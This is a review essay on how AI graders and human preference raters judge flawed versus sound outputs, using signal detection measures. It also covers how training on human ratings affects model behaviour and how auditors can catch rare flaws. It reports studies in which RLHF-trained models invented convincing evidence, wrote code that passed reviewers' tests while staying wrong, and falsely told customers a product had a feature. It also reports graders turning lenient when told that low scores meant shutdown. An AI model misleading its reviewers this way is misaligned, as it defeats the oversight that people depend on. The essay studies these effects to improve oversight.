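The same leniency can do harm when the mix of errors is different. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems in which a critic model checks draft proofs. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier work accepted drafts at seven stages, while a fresh critic rejected every one. Human referees judged the proof incomplete.

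The researchers could not identify a single mechanism that explains why the earlier repair makes graders lenient. On Ministral, an earlier exchange in which the model found and fixed a real error lowered false alarms by a further 5.6 points. If the model were continuing in the tone of the conversation, finding an error should have made it stricter. The result also covers only models that respond to framing, because the researchers had screened out the two Gemma models, one of which showed a small effect in the opposite direction.

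Letting the two Qwen models reason before answering had a much larger effect than any of these changes in context. Their false-alarm rates fell from 18.5 and 23.2 percent to about 6 percent, and the earlier repair still lowered the rate by about one more percentage point.

### Longer records, more rejections

AI systems often deliver their work with a record of the steps they say they took. A long, diligent-looking record might make a grader trust flawed work, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. In one, the user wanted a budget French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The correct version recommended Le Sel, and the flawed version recommended Chateau West, which was too expensive. The screen always showed a customer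 review that revealed the problem.

The researchers varied only the record. Some graders saw none, some saw a four-step summary, and some saw a detailed account of checking each criterion. The longest version also contained a claim to have verified the particular criterion that the flawed recommendation violated. These are the results when the reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about:

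| Record | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claimed verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The detailed record made graders more suspicious of sound work. The flat d′ is less informative than it looks, because hit rates of 99 or 100 percent left the graders almost no room to improve. In an experiment with errors that are harder to spot, a long record might help graders notice them or, as people feared, might hide them.

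Many of these false alarms were also reasonable. The prompt told graders to verify claims against the evidence, and they couldn't do that without knowing which restaurant a review described. They gave this reason in about 60 percent of cases, but never after the researchers labeled the reviews. Even with labeled reviews, false alarms rose from 25 percent with no record to 65 percent with the longest one for Qwen3-next-80b, and from 5 to 30 percent for Gemma-3-27b. The two Claude models showed no clear effect of the record with or without labels.

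Chen and colleagues calculate that in a set of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, adding the detailed record to unlabeled reviews would catch about seven more flawed recommendations but reject 105 more sound ones. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm can also lead another model to change correct work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a grader that rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17, and the model that had solved it then changed its answer to 7.

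### Telling graders what their verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told graders about the consequences of their verdicts. Three models judged whether 1,520 answers were safe. The ordinary prompt described the grader only as a helpful assistant. Other versions added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

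The paper reports leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this total includes comparisons in which nothing changed. The published tables show that graders became more lenient in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and became stricter in 16, so the lenient and unchanged comparisons add up to 56, not 58. Most of the leniency was on HarmBench, one of the two sets of harmful requests used, where graders flagged 2.7 percentage points fewer answers on average. On WildGuard, the other set, they flagged only 0.5 points fewer on average, with 16 comparisons more lenient and 13 stricter.

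The HarmBench results look like a pure criterion shift. Averaged over the three graders and three consequences, the hit rate fell from 61.1 to 57.0 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5.9 to 4.6 percent. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.85 to 1.86, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

It's less certain that the consequences caused the shift. If graders were responding to them, they should have become stricter when high scores would send a model to millions of users, but they became more lenient in that case too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any high stakes make a model avoid conflict. But they didn't test a prompt with an irrelevant addition of the same length, so the extra text alone could have caused the shift.

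The paper also reports that one grader's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 judgments, and concludes that reading such reasoning won't reveal the bias. But the search for these mentions may have failed, because its list included "consequence" and "production", ordinary words that a model discussing dangerous chemicals would probably use at least once.

### Telling graders how many cases to expect

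A stated base rate gives a grader a legitimate reason to change its criterion, and probability theory determines by how much. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* with six small open-weight models, each before and after post-training (the further training that turns a model into an assistant). The models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, so the base rate was the share of AI-written texts, not flawed ones. The prompt gave this share as 20, 50 or 80 percent.

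At 20 percent, the odds that a text is AI-written are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. At 80 percent, they are 4 to 1. Going from 20 to 80 percent therefore multiplies an ideal observer's odds for every text by 16, which raises the log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The last two columns show what each shift would mean for a text that gave no clue either way, if the model started from even odds and moved equally in both directions.

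| | Shift in log-odds | Probability of AI at 20% | Probability of AI at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 20% | 80% |
| Original models, smallest shift | 0.18 | 48% | 52% |
| Original models, largest shift | 1.40 | 33% | 67% |
| Five post-trained models, smallest shift | 3.67 | 14% | 86% |
| Five post-trained models, largest shift | 10.93 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The original models therefore underreacted to the base rate, while five of the six post-trained models overreacted to it. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by only 1.21. The overreaction was partly due to the post-trained models giving more extreme odds in general. Changing the wording to name the human share first also cut one model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61.

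Like the other manipulations, telling the models a base rate mostly moved the criterion. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to vary, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. Telling a grader the true base rate can still improve accuracy by moving c to a better value, but a grader that reacts four times as strongly as it should will call nearly everything AI-written when told that most of it is.

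### Decisive objections to good and bad papers

The experiments so far changed a grader's stance and observed its verdicts. Jin (2026) instead asked whether AI reviewers are harsher on worse work, in *What Makes a Good AI Review?* He ran four AI peer-review systems on 48 AI safety papers, half of them accepted by major conferences and half rejected. He then compared the systems' objections with how the area chair, the senior reviewer who makes the recommendation, had treated the human reviewers' concerns.

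A single-prompt system running on Claude Opus marked 49 percent of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52 percent on rejected papers, so its severity ratings gave an author almost no help in telling a fatal problem from a minor one. It did find 68 percent of the problems that had led to the rejections. On one accepted paper, a human reviewer noted that a measure lacked formal validation, and the authors resolved the issue. The AI reviewer called the same issue a fatal flaw.

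The exception was a system of several cooperating agents, which marked 10 percent of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 21 percent on rejected ones. It achieved this partly by calling few concerns decisive, and it found only 31 percent of the problems that had led to the papers' rejection.

The area chairs' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging the systems. Accepted papers can have serious flaws, but Jin counted every decisive objection to an accepted paper as a mistake. The systems also read the final versions of accepted papers but the original submissions of rejected ones, which should have made the two groups easier to tell apart. For most systems, another model had to infer from the text which concerns were decisive, so the percentages are approximate.

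### When a false alarm is a real error

A faulty answer key can make a careful reviewer look harsh, as Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They altered one fact in each set of source passages, had models answer questions from the altered text, and asked AI graders to check the answers against the originals. In one set, a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35 percent. The answer key counted an answer as flawed only if it repeated the planted falsehood.

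The graders' task was broader, because they had to flag any factual error. One question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. The answer avoided the planted error but wrongly credited the SEC with an accounting rule that came from the FASB, a different body. A grader caught this mistake, but it counted as a false alarm under the answer key.

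A human reviewer examined 25 such false alarms. In 22, the grader had found a real error missing from the key; in two, the key had the wrong label for the answer; and one was unclear. One person judged these cases, and the sample was chosen to explain the disagreements, so these counts don't show what share of false alarms in general are real errors.

Suppose a grader flags 80 of 100 answers marked flawed in the key and 20 of 100 marked sound. Its d′ appears to be 1.68. If 18 of those 20 flags point to real errors and the 80 unflagged answers marked sound really are sound, the grader has flagged 98 of 118 flawed answers and 2 of 82 sound ones, for a d′ of about 2.9. This underestimate is largest for the most careful reviewers. If a strict prompt leads a grader to find more unlisted errors, scoring against a narrow key will count them only as false alarms, so Skeptic B will look like Skeptic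 A.

Other keys are more reliable. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's check of 50 false alarms, only one seemed to come from a mistake in the key, probably because annotators had examined every step of those solutions. Benchmarks that rely on running code are somewhere in between. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few cases in which a model rightly rejected a program that had passed all of the benchmark's tests. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant task, nearly half of the false alarms with labeled reviews cited real evidence against the recommended restaurant. Some of those rejections may have been defensible, which would make the graders less harsh than the table suggests.

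### What carries over to people

Instructions and context easily move an AI grader's criterion, but there is little sign that they improve its d′. Much of the evidence on people points the same way, though particular effects can differ in direction. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction, whereas models asked to supply a fix flagged more correct code. In a side experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, one model's false-alarm rate also rose by about three points when it had to make a repair only if it reported an error. A person might overlook a doubtful error to avoid the extra work, but these models showed no sign of doing so.

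Displays of confidence may also affect people and AI graders differently. Park and colleagues' participants reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning, while several of Chen and colleagues' AI graders rejected more work when it came with claims of thorough checking. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a prediction of the human result based on those models would have been wrong. Models also differ from one another, and the same sentence can have a large effect on one and none on another.

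AI graders are also a poor guide to whether skepticism makes people check more. In most of these experiments, the prompt contained all the evidence the model would ever get, so a strict instruction could only change how the model read that evidence. A person who becomes suspicious can look for more, for example by opening the company's filing. Gathering new evidence can matter a lot for models too. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

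## What to tell the people whose ratings train models

A chatbot user who accepts a wrong answer usually harms only themselves, but when a preference rater accepts one, training makes the model more likely to give similar answers to everyone.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for models that agree with users' false beliefs. In the paper's idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Training therefore multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by e^(β(r₁ − r₂)).

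Suppose a model gives a fluent wrong answer and a plain correct one equally often, and raters prefer the wrong one 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, e^(r₁ − r₂) is then 55/45, or about 1.22, so training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.22^β. The trained model gives the wrong answer 73 percent of the time with β at 5, and 88 percent with β at 10. If raters had instead preferred the correct answer 55 percent of the time, the wrong one would have fallen to 12 percent with β at 10, so a slight improvement in raters' judgment can greatly reduce how often the model is wrong.

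### Training that made errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can also make a model's errors more convincing. In the study, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a model's program, which they could run. The reviewers saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

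The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, they rewarded passing two easy tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts overall |
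|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more accurate. In the first story condition, reviewers did worse than chance.

Reviewers didn't miss flaws out of laziness. They used the full three minutes on each story, spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. But after training, the story model invented more believable evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' tests. In signal detection terms, the evidence of a flaw had become weaker, and reviewers can't make up for that just by being more willing to flag outputs.

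Other researchers later inspected the code and doubted that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. In the story task, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained was usually given only the opening, and the critics estimated that about 88 percent of these excerpts contained too little information to answer the question. They then repeated the Chatbot Arena condition with the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent, while in the original setup it had stayed near 50.

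This critique seriously weakens the claim that misleading answers are a normal result of RLHF, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the critics reran only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's team replied that they withheld the story deliberately, since a hurried human judge can't read all of it either. Both sides used small models that are now old. Still, the dispute suggests that a rater who can't see the source may also end up rewarding whatever sounds right.

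More recently, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Llama model in a simulated shop before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8 percent of cases before training and 67.9 percent after. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

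The model also said yes more often when the feature was there (97.8 percent of the time, up from 87.5). Before training, a "yes" was about 7.4 times as likely for a product with the feature as for one without it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from it. But a professional rater who checks the product description wouldn't be satisfied by a false "yes", so this result applies best to training on quick reactions from users.

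### The rating question decides which errors count

Raters may also overlook errors because nobody asked about them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

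The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. Part of this difference may be statistical, because crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and noisy marks make any relationship look weaker. The effect on training is similar, though, because an error that raters overlook can't lower the score.

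In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write cautiously, assertively or in their usual way, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks of a sample. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Crowdworkers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
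| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every mark was right, these rates imply that they caught at most about 57 percent of the errors in cautious texts and 9 percent in assertive ones. The reported percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 texts per style, so the figures are imprecise. The marks also reflect a majority vote, and individual crowdworkers probably caught somewhat more. Still, the gap is large, and the crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up.

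The group that checked for errors also gave overall scores. Hosking and colleagues report in an appendix that almost every kind of error correlated more strongly with these scores than with the scores from the group that only rated quality. They call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for particular errors first changed what people valued in the whole answer.

The comparison doesn't quite prove it, because in the first case the same people supplied the error marks and the scores. Anyone who disliked a text could have marked more errors in it and scored it lower. There are signs of this in the data. When crowdworkers saw a response to the wrong prompt, they marked it as less factual, although its facts had nothing to do with the prompt. A better test would compare both groups' scores with errors found by a third party.

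In the published averages, checking for errors did not make people consistently harsher. Averaged across the systems, the error checkers' overall scores were about 0.06 points lower than the other group's in the first experiment and about 0.07 points higher in the second. So the checklist may have changed which answers people liked without reducing how many they liked, which is more promising than the general harshness that warnings can produce.

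### How stable a rating is

Instructions can improve ratings only if raters apply them roughly the same way each time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers and later judged some pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). They repeated their choice 74 percent of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, that difference could be chance, but it makes sense that slight preferences are less reliable.

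*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports large inconsistencies in existing rating data. One person scored the same routine reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These are extreme cases, but when people rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time.

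A developer might respond by dropping inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this would change the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts, because the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. But consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look very consistent, so screening for consistency could simply select harsh raters.

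Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On some trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

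The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. Participants made them before the swap, with both responses in view, whereas the later page showed only one. But the result shows that a sensible-sounding reason written afterward is poor evidence that the rater compared the answers carefully. It would be safer to ask raters for the errors before they choose.

Wu also reversed some of the labels in a set of preference data to see whether developers would notice. In a small reward model, reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16 percent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, while halving the gap in a larger model took about 33 percent. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a serious decline in the quality of ratings.

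### Harshness cancels in a pair, but not in a thumbs-down

The effect of a skeptical instruction also depends on the rating task. A rater who becomes equally suspicious of both answers in a pair still picks the same one. With single scores or thumbs up and down, the extra harshness lowers the recorded ratings.

The table shows this for the trusting reader and the two skeptics from the opening example, and a fourth rater who is much harsher than the trusting reader but no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones (d′ of 1.39, c of −1). Each rater gives a thumbs-down to every answer they would flag. In the last column, the rater compares one sound and one flawed answer and picks the one with less evidence of a flaw.

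| Rater | Sound answers with thumbs up | Flawed answers with thumbs up | Picks the sound answer in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| Skeptic A (harsher) | 81% | 30% | 84% |
| Very harsh rater | 38% | 5% | 84% |
| Skeptic B (sharper) | 95% | 30% | 94% |

When ratings are thumbs up or down, some extra harshness can help if one person rates everything. The gap between sound and flawed answers is 35 points for the trusting reader and 51 for Skeptic A, but only 33 for the very harsh rater.

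Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings become misleading when raters with different standards judge different answers. The trusting reader approves 60 percent of flawed answers, while the very harsh rater approves 38 percent of sound ones. If the trusting reader rated most of the flawed answers and the very harsh rater most of the sound ones, a model trained on the combined ratings would learn to prefer flawed answers. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning answers to raters at random and adjusting for each rater's usual severity.

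Pairs aren't completely safe, because a rater may be more suspicious of one answer than the other. For example, a correct but surprising answer might appear beside a wrong but familiar one. If suspicion adds half a standard deviation of apparent evidence against the correct answer, the chance that the trusting reader picks it falls from 84 to 74 percent. If suspicion adds a full standard deviation, it falls to 61 percent. An AI label on only one answer could have a similar effect, as Iannone and colleagues' experiment with security patches suggested.

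A "both bad" option also brings back the problem of severity, since the rater has to decide how flawed the answers must be before choosing it. The option may still be worth offering, because a forced choice between two wrong answers rewards one of them.

### What general suspicion might teach a model

A rater who is afraid of missing an error has reason to prefer an answer that commits to very little. If many raters preferred such answers, training would probably produce a model that hedges. This is an inference, but an early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, offers some support for it. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model, says its developers suspected that such hedging arose partly because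 they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about uncertainty. The developers didn't test this by training a model on ratings collected without that instruction.

When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the texts contained fewer factual errors than usual, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the share of refusals also rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. A rater who only counted factual errors would reward this behavior. Raters who judged overall quality gave the cautious texts the lowest scores, and an instruction that made them think only about errors could remove that penalty.

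Suspicious raters could also teach a model to avoid correct answers that sound wrong. Most of Beck and colleagues' participants flagged one correct emissions figure because they didn't know the accounting behind it. If preference raters made the same kind of mistake often enough, the model would learn to give the answers non-experts expect. Nobody seems to have tested whether skeptical instructions make this worse during training.

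### What raters hear now

Published rating instructions differ on whether correctness matters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters with science or engineering degrees saw a reference answer and put correctness first. They considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie, and they could answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked six people to compare programming answers by how well they suited a particular kind of user, and told them that correctness was not the criterion. Either instruction can be reasonable for its purpose, but ratings of the second kind shouldn't be used to train a model for accuracy.

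Developers also influence raters' standards by choosing whom to hire. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75 percent as a soft cutoff. This can keep out careless raters, but unless someone has independently established the correct answers, it can also keep out people who notice errors the researchers miss.

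No published trial appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to trusting or skeptical instructions and measured how well they chose between sound and flawed answers. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two short drives in a driving game was better. Changing only the wording of the question shifted some choices between the drive that earned more points and the drive with better decisions, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Training people to follow a rule worked better, though it failed when they had to apply the rule in a new setting, possibly because they were tired.

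Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people judged differently when they believed their judgments would train an AI system. A rater might, for example, penalize a small error heavily to make the model less likely to repeat it. This is another reason not to assume that a message about suspicion will affect preference raters the way it affects ordinary readers.

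The missing trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give each group of raters a different instruction, either a neutral one, a general call for skepticism, or a request to check particular facts, and show them pairs with one sound and one flawed answer. The flawed answer should be more assertive in half of the pairs and more cautious in the other half. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 84 to 87 percent would take roughly 2,200 choices per group, and more in practice, because choices by the same rater aren't independent. The researchers should then train a model on each group's ratings and measure its errors and hedging.

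### Instructions worth giving

Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to rely on evidence from related tasks. The best-supported instruction is to check specific things: "Before you choose, look up the names, figures and quotations that the answer depends on." Code reviewers found many more security flaws when they were given targeted instructions. This support is moderate, because the evidence comes from code and mostly lacks false-alarm rates. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also missed most factual errors despite being told to search the web. Raters therefore need the source beside the answer and a quota that leaves time to read it.

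A developer can also change the order of the task: "Mark the factual errors in each answer first, and then say which answer is better." Hosking and colleagues' priming result suggests that raters will then give errors more weight in their final choice, and the averages show no sign that raters become harsher overall. The evidence is weak to moderate, since the correlations might have risen anyway. Marking errors takes extra time, but the marks are useful in themselves, and a developer can check them against known answers.

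When a question has a right answer, raters should judge correctness first and use tone, length and formatting only to choose between equally correct answers. There is fairly good evidence that an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice, but none of these studies tested whether telling people to disregard tone helps them do so. Asking raters to check the most confident claim in each answer may work better than asking them not to be impressed by it.

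To avoid training a model to hedge, the guidelines could add: "Don't prefer an answer because it is cautious, or reject one because it is surprising, until you have checked it." Raters should prefer a clear answer to a vague one if the facts support it. This instruction is based mostly on inference and on OpenAI's suspicion about InstructGPT, but it is easy to add. Examples would probably make it easier to follow, such as a definite correct answer beside one that needlessly says nobody can know.

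Raters also need a way to say "both are wrong" or "I can't judge this." OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed people's answers greatly, which suggests that many had been giving opinions they didn't hold. There is no direct evidence that these options improve a trained model. A developer should watch how often each rater uses them, since a very suspicious rater may reject most pairs and a tired one may skip the hard ones.

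"Be skeptical of the AI" is probably not worth including by itself. The general warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had only a small effect, and being equally suspicious of both answers in a pair has no effect. Telling raters that the model is usually right is also of little use, because it doesn't help them decide which answer is better. If raters are told that an AI wrote the answers, they should be told this about both.

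Practice with feedback has better support. Jones and colleagues' participants learned how reliable an advisor was only when they got feedback, but the feedback also made them follow a good advisor too readily. Practice pairs therefore shouldn't teach a simple rule about whom or what to trust. The assertive answer should be right in some pairs and wrong in others, and so should the surprising answer. Developers can then mix similar pairs into the regular work and judge raters by how often they pick the sound answer, not by how many answers they reject or how consistently they score.

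## What to tell auditors looking for rare flaws

An auditor may read hundreds of sound outputs for every one with a serious flaw, and missing that one can do great harm. False alarms usually matter less in an audit than in rating, because a colleague can recheck a flagged output before anyone acts on it. The case for judging harshly is therefore stronger in an audit, and a short calculation shows when it is worth the extra work.

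### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Suppose a share p of the outputs are flawed. Before anyone reads an output, the odds that it is flawed are p/(1 − p). If what the auditor then sees is L times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, the odds become L × p/(1 − p). Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the correct verdict. Flagging pays when the odds of a flaw multiplied by M come to at least A, which means when

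L ≥ (1 − p)/p × A/M.

Peh and colleagues give a version of the same rule that counts the value of correct verdicts separately. In the bell-curve model, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the rule's right-hand side, divided by d′. The best c rises as flaws become rarer and falls as misses become more serious.

Here are the readers from the opening example with 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed:

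| Reader | Flaws caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| Skeptic A (harsher) | 70 | about 1,911 | 3.5% |
| Skeptic B (sharper) | 70 | 495 | 12.4% |

Skeptic A catches 30 more flaws than the trusting reader and raises about 1,416 more false alarms. Harshness alone is therefore worthwhile only if missing a flaw is more than about 47 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If 20 percent of the outputs were flawed, that threshold would be about 2 times.

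If each follow-up takes ten minutes, every extra flaw that Skeptic A finds takes about eight hours of work. That is worth it to catch a fatal drug dose, but not a misspelled name. Following up the extra flags is still better than checking at random. Rechecking 1,446 outputs picked at random from those the trusting reader had passed would instead find about nine flaws.

Neither reader's criterion is likely to be exactly right. This is where the rule puts the best one for someone with their d′ of 1.39:

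| Cost of a miss | Best c | Flaws caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 1.65 | 17 | about 95 |
| 47 false alarms | 0.54 | 56 | about 1,080 |
| 100 false alarms | −0.01 | 76 | about 2,430 |
| 1,000 false alarms | −1.66 | 99 | about 8,250 |

If one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, even the trusting reader flags too much. Her 60 misses and 495 false alarms together are worse than missing all 100 flaws would be. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best policy is to follow up on most outputs, and an organization in that position should probably give every output the full check.

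These sums treat each flaw as a separate loss. Often, though, an auditor only has to discover that a fault exists so that the developer can fix it. If the fault appears in five of the outputs and the chances of catching each one are independent, the trusting reader has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one and Skeptic A has a nearly 100 percent chance, so harshness matters most for flaws that appear only once.

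### Rare flaws are easier to miss

The readers in these tables keep the same criterion however rare flaws are, but real people change theirs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

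Low prevalence also affects experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. The news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the later session. A test session differs from a working clinic in other ways, so prevalence may not account for the whole gap.

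One kind of flaw can be very rare even when flaws in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, an auditor who regularly finds wrong dates may still miss a forged quotation if forged quotations are very rare.

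*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

The cost rule supports a shift in this direction. When the base rate falls from 50 to 1 percent, a flag requires evidence 99 times as strong, unless misses also become more serious. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd can reasonably give up early if the friend is probably not there, but giving up early is dangerous for an auditor whose rare targets are the ones that matter most.

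Feedback can make auditors more likely to miss rare flaws. In the meta-analysis, people who learned the right answer after every trial shifted their criterion by about one standard deviation more than people without feedback (p = .034). Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation that nothing is there strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some sorting tasks. Caruso and colleagues cite work by Levari and colleagues in which people gradually broadened a category as its members became rarer. An auditor who rarely sees a dangerous answer might start to flag rude ones as dangerous.

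Vigilance may fade after a single correct result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

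Telling auditors that rare flaws are important may not help much. One of the mammography researchers writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the tendency to miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of these misses to lapses of attention, which people can't prevent just by deciding to. Rewards may help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they reduce this tendency.

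A forceful warning that the machine can be wrong may help more than a mild one. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested people who searched mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. When the software was wrong, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. A mild statement about its drawbacks did not reduce this over-reliance, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions did, including when cancers were less common.

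### Planting known flaws

If people miss flaws because they rarely see any, an organization can show them more. Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners who spot one that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such seeded errors improve detection of real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. One display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in a single block. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and the false-alarm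 rate stayed below about 2 percent throughout.

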